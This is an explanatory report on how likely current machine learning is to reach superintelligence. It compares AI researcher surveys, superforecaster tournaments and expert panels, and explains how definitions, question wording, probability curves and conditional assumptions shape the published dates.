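# How likely current machine learning is to reach superintelligence: estimates from experts and prediction markets

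## What is being forecast and how to read a dated probability

Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Over the past decade, AI researchers, experienced forecasters, traders and mathematical modelers have estimated when one might appear or, much more often, when AI will merely match people. Their estimates range from 2027 to the second half of the century and beyond.

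Part of that spread is real disagreement about the technology, but a good part comes from people answering different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations. To compare two dates, a reader therefore needs to know what event each forecaster had in mind, what probability goes with each date, and what each forecaster assumed.

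### What "current methods" means

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names four drivers of their progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and software that lets the network act as an agent. He says all four have kept working so far.

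In pretraining, the network processes a huge amount of text and tries to predict each next fragment. After each guess, a training program slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make the right fragment more likely next time. The network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning because these help it predict. Pretraining is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on code. Developers call refinement after pretraining "post-training", and the news site heise online, in *AI Safety Report 2026*, describes it as a growing focus of efforts to improve AI.

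Extra computation at answering time gives the model longer to work without changing its network. The model writes out intermediate steps, or tries several solutions and compares them, before it replies. Agent software is an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions, such as running a search, executing code or editing a file. It returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the job is finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several developers had adopted answering-time computation, and that agents had become more reliable at long tasks with less human oversight.

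### The milestones, from loosest to most demanding

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the vaguest of the terms. RAND Europe (2025), a policy research institute, defined it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which leaves open what work counts and how much of it is "most". In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below but cannot say exactly when they enter. Ord thinks AI is already reaching the cloud's edge, and he mentions a *Nature* article that counts present systems as AGI. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, mostly replaces the term with narrower milestones.

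Two of those marks concern AI research itself. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must also be good at choosing experiments and learning from them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR could still be poor at law or medicine. Forecasters watch for it because a machine that does AI research might make every later milestone arrive sooner.

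Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. To meet AI Futures Project's test, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if placed in the present-day economy with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace and colleagues told respondents that it arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Read literally, this is harder than TED-AI, because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house as well as desk work, and the machine must also be cheaper. Full automation of labour, in the same survey, arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it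 better and more cheaply than human workers.

Definitions of HLMI set different thresholds, though. Most respondents to the survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) saw a less demanding version, in which machines only have to beat the median person paid to do each task, on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites an even less demanding version, in which machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

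Superintelligence is the most demanding milestone. AI Futures Project quantifies the word "much" in its definition by requiring that, on nearly every kind of cognitive work, the gap between the machine and the best humans be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The factor of two is a convention, but it makes clear that matching the best expert is not enough. The milestones may not arrive in order of difficulty. Superintelligence in this sense concerns only cognitive work, so it could arrive while robots are still clumsy or expensive. HLMI, which read literally also covers physical work, would then come later.

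Most published forecasts are about AGI or a similar milestone rather than superintelligence, probably because human performance gives forecasters a benchmark. They can compare a machine with a paid worker, or its computing power with estimates for the brain, but they have no equally convenient benchmark for capabilities beyond human level. AI Futures Project calls the literature on what follows the full automation of AI research "even more nascent" than the literature on AGI dates.

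A probability of superintelligence therefore also requires an estimate of how long it would take to get there from HLMI. When Grace and colleagues asked about this, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance thirty years after. If HLMI arrives in 2034, those answers imply a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2036. Someone who expects machines to speed up their own improvement would use a far higher probability, but would still need to estimate it.

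### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters can agree on the milestone but give dates for different stages of it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then people use it widely in products and workflows. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

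The gaps can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take as long, since software spreads through data centres almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. But the distinction holds even if the gaps are short. In their example, a computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". They could both be right if a laboratory has its system in 2030 and customers, regulators and employers then take fifteen years to work out what to do with it.

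Most forecasting methods are meant to predict whether a capability will exist, not whether it will be adopted. Grace and colleagues wrote "Think feasibility, not adoption" into both of their questions about human-level performance, yet they suspect that some respondents still took full automation of labour to require adoption. Specialists make this mistake too. Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording expressly excludes.

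### Curves, medians and conditions

A complete forecast is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then, so it never falls. Grace and colleagues built theirs from three points per person. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the averaged curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A headline date of 2047 is therefore compatible with a sizeable chance of HLMI by 2036.

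The median is the year in which the curve passes 50%. The most likely single year, or mode, is the one in which the curve climbs most steeply. It often comes before the median, because the event cannot happen earlier than today but could be delayed indefinitely. Ord's example is a forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The most likely year was 2028, though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10% mark was 2027, and the 90% mark was some year after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the lopsided shape is typical, and it explains why Ord distrusts any single year as a summary. He remarks that most people treat a named year as a deadline, after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

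Confusing the mode with the median has already led to bad reporting. The title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the year its authors considered most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, had compared that year with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than the mismatched figures suggested.

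A median leaves out much of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with the same chance each year if it has not happened already. The yearly chance *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 6.7%. (A yearly chance of 5% would give only about 40% over ten years, because the event can happen for the first time only once.) If the yearly chance instead starts at about 1.2% and rises by the same amount every year, it reaches 12% in the tenth year. The median is still ten years, but the probabilities for other dates are different.

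| Chance that the event has happened within | Constant yearly chance | Rising yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29% | 17% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 15 years | 65% | 79% |
| 20 years | 75% | 94% |

With a constant chance, the most likely single year for the event is the first; with the rising chance, it is the ninth. If five years pass without the event, a forecaster who assumes a constant chance should still put the median ten years away, so moving the date five years later is not a mistake. A forecaster who assumes the rising chance should now put the median a little over six years away. A median that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting unless the reader knows the shape of the forecaster's probability curve.

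Many forecasts also carry a condition. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but did not attach that assumption to full automation of labour. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate the chance that the condition holds and make a forecast for the case where it fails. In an invented example, a milestone has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of avoiding a slowdown is 75%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Someone who agrees with every technical judgement behind such a forecast but thinks governments or companies are likely to intervene will end up well below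 the published figure.

### Whether, when and by what means

Public arguments about superintelligence tend to confuse three questions: whether it will ever arrive, whether it will arrive by 2036, and whether current methods will produce it. The probability that it ever arrives must be at least as high as the probability that it arrives by 2036, which must be at least as high as the probability that it arrives by 2036 through current methods. Any estimates within those limits are coherent, such as 95% for "ever", 40% for "by 2036" and 25% for "by 2036 through current methods".

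AI Futures Project treats the first two questions separately, holding that superintelligence will eventually be built but that nobody can confidently name the year. The question of method is harder to pin down, because current methods might be sufficient in principle but miss 2036 if chips, energy or investment run short, and superintelligence might arrive by then even if they are insufficient. In the AI Futures Project announcement of its model, Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that present systems are limited by learning little from experience once in use and by needing far more data than people do. He is not sure that AI must overcome either limitation before it can automate most AI research, and he expects new paradigms to follow soon after that automation. On this view, current methods would produce AI that can do the research, and that AI would find whatever further methods superintelligence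 required.

Whether that counts as current methods "reaching" superintelligence depends partly on how "reaching" is defined, and a forecaster who gives only a date does not have to settle the question. A probability of superintelligence by 2036 by any method is therefore only an upper limit on the chance that current methods get there by then without some further discovery.

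## Surveys of AI researchers

By 2014, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked AI researchers when they expected human-level AI. The research group AI Impacts has run four similar surveys since 2016, the latest dating from December 2024. Researchers usually answer around the middle of this century, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### The surveys from 2014 to 2024

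*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey meant to find how likely the best experts thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within various periods. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A short version of the paper appeared in 2014, so these answers are at least twelve years old and predate ChatGPT and similar systems.

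Katja Grace leads AI Impacts' survey series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Her team invites everyone it can reach who has recently published in leading machine-learning venues, using two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, about 17% of those invited responded in 2022, and 15% of roughly 20,000 responded in 2023. The surveys are comparable with one another because their questions have stayed almost identical, but not with the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used different definitions.

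| Year of survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | about 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, and corrections to its code and data later shifted that figure by a year. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the expected wait had shortened by about eight years in the six years between surveys. If a group expects something at a fixed date and sees little that surprises it, its expected wait should shrink by roughly the time that passes.

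Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved thirteen years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey went out in the autumn, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety.

Answers about particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as writing songs or folding laundry. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Respondents thought most of these tasks were less than a decade away, so there was less room for movement. Even so, HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it is odd that its expected date moved thirteen years earlier when the dates for the sampled tasks moved by an average of only one. The list may omit the tasks that researchers expect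 AI to master last. Or the thirteen-year shift may partly reflect a change in researchers' general impression of how fast AI is moving, rather than a reassessment of each task.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expectations had moved earlier again. But at least one estimate, for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, moved later. The 2023 respondents thought this was 27 years away, in about 2050, while Todd gives the 2024 median as about 2054. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

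The respondents disagree a good deal about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, perhaps more than they realise. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on its timing differed from those of the typical AI researcher. Only 10% answered "a lot" and 44% answered "not much", yet individual forecasts varied very widely. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents.

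### How many answers become one curve

The year 2047 was calculated from the survey answers, and no respondent may have given it. Suppose one person's three points are 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve to these points by choosing the gamma distribution that comes closest. Gamma distributions are a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis. In cumulative form, each curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Adjusting two numbers usually can't make the curve pass through all three points exactly, so it may miss each of the person's answers slightly.

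The next step is to average the curves. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability that respondent *i* gives to arrival by year *t*, and there are *n* respondents, the combined forecast is

*F(t)* = [*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*] / *n*

and the headline date is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50%.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches certainty, so the method cannot represent the view of any respondents who think HLMI may never arrive. It also extrapolates beyond the years people were asked about. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually no more than 50 years ahead, so for them the 2023 survey's estimates for years after 2073 come from the shape of the curve. The median for full automation of labour, 2116, is 43 years beyond that point, so it is better to read it as "a long time" than as a date.

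Averaging also mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people, which matters most for near-term forecasts. If one of ten respondents is certain that HLMI will exist by 2027 and the other nine are certain that it will not, the average probability is 10%, although nobody gave that answer and the median is zero. The published 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 need not reflect such an extreme split, but a confident minority can produce most of a figure like that. A larger sample makes the estimate of the average more precise without reducing either the uncertainty or the disagreement, and Grace and colleagues warn against reading the narrower error band of 2023 as a sign that researchers had started to agree.

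*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an AI Impacts reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, gives some idea of how much these choices matter. Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations, and advises against reducing the result to a single median year. In his summary, experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. Based on the standard HLMI result alone, the probability for 2048 would be about 50%.

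Combining the two questions cannot explain all of that drop. In 2047 the standard HLMI curve is at 50%, and the curve for full automation is above 10%, which it reached in 2037. An equal mixture of the two would therefore be at least 30%. The rest of the drop to 20% has to come from other decisions in the analysis that involve no new information about AI, such as how to fit each person's answers and how to combine or weight them.

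### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts asks a random half of its respondents to name years and the other half to give probabilities, to test whether the wording affects their answers. If it doesn't, the two halves should produce about the same curve.

Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked to name years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by about 2040. Those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, by about 2057. Earlier surveys in the series showed a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which version yields better forecasts, so they weight the two equally, which produces the familiar estimate of 2047.

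One guess is that the two wordings produce different answers because a list of dates running to 50 years ahead makes a 50-year wait look ordinary to respondents, while asking for the year by which the probability reaches 90% prompts them to imagine the event happening. The shift towards earlier dates is better supported than any particular date, because wording affects the dates but cannot explain the change between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

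### Asking about tasks or about occupations

Asking about jobs instead of tasks produces a much bigger gap between forecasts. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, which is about tasks, and another 774 answered the question on full automation of labour, which is about occupations. The two medians were 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The largest one-year change in the HLMI date was 13 years.

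Because of this gap, the surveys' estimate for the next decade also depends on which question is used. If the probability of HLMI rises evenly from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it reaches 28% in 2036, while the probability of full automation is still below 10% that year.

The two results appear incompatible. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues make the gap look less strange than it is because they report it with their own weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. A delay before the last jobs were automated would make sense under that definition, but the 2023 respondents were given one that covered "every task".

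The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether researchers expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then hold it back for several generations while it continues to do AI research. Probably few of them do. The surveyors gave the two questions to different groups, so the contradiction is between the groups' answers, and no respondent had to notice it.

Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap but list several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue undisrupted, so the people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot be the main cause. In 2037 the HLMI curve is at about 30% and the full-automation curve is at 10%. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to believe there was at least a two-in-three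 chance that something would badly disrupt science within fourteen years.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs, their own field, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will presumably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

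If that is right, the earlier date may be the distorted one. Full automation requires automating every occupation, so respondents should consider the last one to be automated. The HLMI respondents may have read "every task" as "nearly every task", which would make 2047 a forecast of something easier than HLMI as defined. The question about occupations may also have made respondents think of physical work, or some may have predicted adoption rather than feasibility. In either of those cases, the 2116 date has little bearing on superintelligence, which requires neither robots nor commercial adoption.

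### Who answers and who does not

The most common objection to these surveys is that most of the researchers invited don't respond. With a 15% response rate, the average for everyone invited could differ greatly from the published result. For example, suppose respondents gave HLMI by 2047 an average probability of 50%, as in the survey, and nonrespondents would have given it a hypothetical 30%. The average for all the researchers would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%.

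AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this kind. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers, similar in size and recruitment, had a 4% response rate. This is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness, but the results could still be biased if the researchers who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

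Grace's team has tried to keep researchers' opinions from affecting whether they take part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents about $50 each and sent repeated reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. People did not leave in large numbers after seeing the questions, as they might have if the content had put off those with certain opinions. However, around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, so a small chance of bias remains.

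Critics also suspect that people with strong views about advanced AI are more willing to take part. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers probably are, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample.

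That is a good check on the survey's findings on extinction, which the FAQ exists mainly to defend, but agreement about risk does not guarantee agreement about timing. The most useful evidence on timing is demographic. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. One exception was people with first degrees from Asia, who were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher and who, as noted above, expected HLMI eleven years sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the date forward, though not by much. Even if half of all the researchers invited had studied in Asia, their share of the sample would fall only from 50% to 42%, and correcting for that would move the date by less than one year (8% of eleven years).

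The biases that AI Impacts could measure are small. It could not measure the opinions of people who never opened the email, and it admits that non-response is hard to eliminate. As one remedy, it suggests offering some researchers far more than $50 to see whether the answers change. In 2024 it gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Out of tens of thousands, twelve did so, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

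A few critics took part in the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he answered it and later regretted doing so. He complains that the extinction scenarios don't make clear what the imagined AI can do or when. The HLMI question is more precise, but the answers for tasks and occupations differed, which suggests that a written definition does not ensure that people have the same thing in mind.

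Payments and reminders can't correct for selection that happens before a survey is sent. People who think AI has great potential are more likely to become AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues list among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Results also depend on which researchers are invited. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from universities and some from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure that divide across the field, but they suggest that surveys of conference authors and of staff at the leading companies could give noticeably different dates, even if everyone replied.

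### Whether researchers can forecast at all

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill and experience in forecasting. Respondents may also know little about non-technical factors that affect AI progress, such as investment or regulation. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

Some answers suggest that respondents misunderstood the question or didn't think very hard about it. In one question, respondents had to estimate how much of the past decade's progress would have been lost with only half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. A surprising number said that none or all of the progress would have been lost. Grace and colleagues suspect that these respondents misread the question.

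The spread of the forecasts is also evidence that they are unreliable. If one researcher expects HLMI in 2030 and another in 2090, at least one of them is wrong by decades. AI Impacts accepts that when answers vary this much, the individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average. The group's average might still be good, since independent mistakes sometimes cancel out. But AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same product launches, so they may share errors, which averaging would not cancel. The thirteen-year jump in 2023 looks like thousands of people changing their minds together.

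Grace defends the survey by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI already relies on some view of the future, and the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She adds that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that they should prompt closer analysis rather than decisions based on the exact numbers. Her argument is a convincing case for running the survey, but her caveats count against quoting 2047 as if it were a measurement. The surveys are better evidence that few researchers consider HLMI impossible this century, and that the dates they expect became much earlier after 2022.

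### Opinion since December 2024

Researchers gave all of the HLMI dates before the results of 2026. Even the survey that AI Impacts published in September of that year records what researchers thought 21 months earlier. Newer surveys cover other questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could favour that policy whether they expected superintelligence in three years or in thirty.

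*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of the AI company Anthropic, which also published the results. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expect AI to be capable of at least 80% of their own current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expect the same for their own work.

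The answers from Anthropic's employees cannot replace a new survey of the field. The employees see new systems early and use them heavily, so they may know something that conference authors do not, but they also chose to work at a company whose plans assume rapid progress, and not all of them are researchers. A Nobel-level discovery is also a much lower bar than HLMI, since a machine could make one without being able to wire a house. If researchers reacted to developments in 2026 as they did to those in 2023, a new survey would give earlier dates than 2047, but the series does not show how much earlier.

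## Panels of experts and superforecasters

AI Impacts recruits respondents separately for each survey, so some of the change in its forecast dates between surveys may come from different people answering. Panel organisers question the same people repeatedly. They also ask for written reasons and score the answers where they can. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two such projects that cover AGI, a tournament in 2022 and a monthly panel that began in 2025.

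Both include superforecasters, who earned the name through accurate forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The tournament questions were mostly about politics and economics over short periods, and it is uncertain whether the same skill applies to forecasting AI decades ahead. Todd found in October 2026 that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts had.

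### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks as well as AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and reasons in teams. Some questions extended to 2100, too late to award prizes based on the outcomes, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring for distant questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

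The AGI question asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. These are the median answers when forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
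| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The median of five AI experts' answers is the third-highest, so the 9% for 2030 is one person's opinion. The larger group of experts thought AGI by 2050 was more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did, which supports the contrast for that year.

The tournament was meant to let people persuade one another. The spread of answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42% among superforecasters but tripled among the AI experts, though one or two changed answers could have caused that in so small a group. The teams with earlier dates pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve with more data and computation. Others replied that scaling might fail and further progress might then require new breakthroughs, and someone raised the possibility that humanity lives in a simulation in which AGI cannot be built.

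A follow-up survey casts doubt on how firmly the superforecasters held their views. Between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 of them gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, whereas linear interpolation between their tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42%. The follow-up used a different definition of AGI, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly, and the institute no longer rewarded accuracy. But the answers were also inconsistent within the survey. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, by 2072. Wording evidently affects experienced forecasters too, as it does respondents to the AI Impacts surveys.

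Groups of forecasters also disagree with each other. Hadshar lists forecasts that Samotsvety made in January 2023, which gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Samotsvety counted a system as AGI if it could pass for human under hostile questioning, when compared with a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. That may be easier than convincing Bostrom, and Samotsvety answered after ChatGPT's release. Still, the two groups were far apart for 2030, at 31% and 1%, but differed by only about six points for 2100, so they disagreed mostly about when in this century AGI would come.

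### Who sits on LEAP

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly through 2028. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its first results, lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Another 60 members are superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

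LEAP's "median expert" is therefore not a typical AI researcher. Policy specialists make up 35% of the experts, while only 20 people, or 6%, work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute found few differences between professions. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. But the 20 employees of leading companies belong to a 76-person industry group, so they could hold unusual views without shifting its median much.

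The panelists' written reasons, which came to 1.7 million words in the first three waves, sometimes reveal disagreements that their forecasts don't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed the boom in data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without adding staff. Two people with these different views can give similar forecasts for the next few years but would react to a market crash in opposite ways.

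In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists again forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the same people answered both times, the rise is a real, though modest, change of opinion.

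Superintelligence would presumably belong at level 10, which experts gave an 11% chance of being reached by 2040 and superforecasters gave 8.5%. These forecasts are only indirect evidence about whether superintelligence will exist by then, because the scale measures effects on society, and a system finished in 2039 might not have had time to change much.

### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

In the same wave, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

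- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such a person performs.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. The fuller definition is the one to use when comparing LEAP with other forecasts.

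The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters had been much more doubtful than the experts about AGI by 2050, but on this question they now expected it slightly sooner.

LEAP's date of 2050 for AGI is later than the 2047 that AI Impacts calculated for HLMI from answers given two and a half years earlier, in 2023. This is surprising because HLMI is mostly the harder milestone. It must do every task more cheaply than a person, while LEAP's AGI need not do physical work and may cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's definition is stricter in other respects, since the system must beat a very good professional, be on sale and convince a majority of the panel. The panels also differ, as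 AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers.

### From conditional dates to overall odds

The year 2050 is easy to misread as the point at which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if a majority agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave a 20% chance that this won't happen. To get an overall probability, multiply the two figures:

P(by year *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by year *t*, given that it happens before 2100)

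| Year | Conditional probability | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so if the conditional probability rises steadily between those dates, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities in the same way gives a 40% chance by 2047.

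LEAP's answers also imply roughly a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, if the 20% for 2039 builds up evenly from the spring of 2026. The figure is lower if the yearly chance starts small and grows. Superintelligence by 2036 would be less likely still, unless it followed AGI almost at once.

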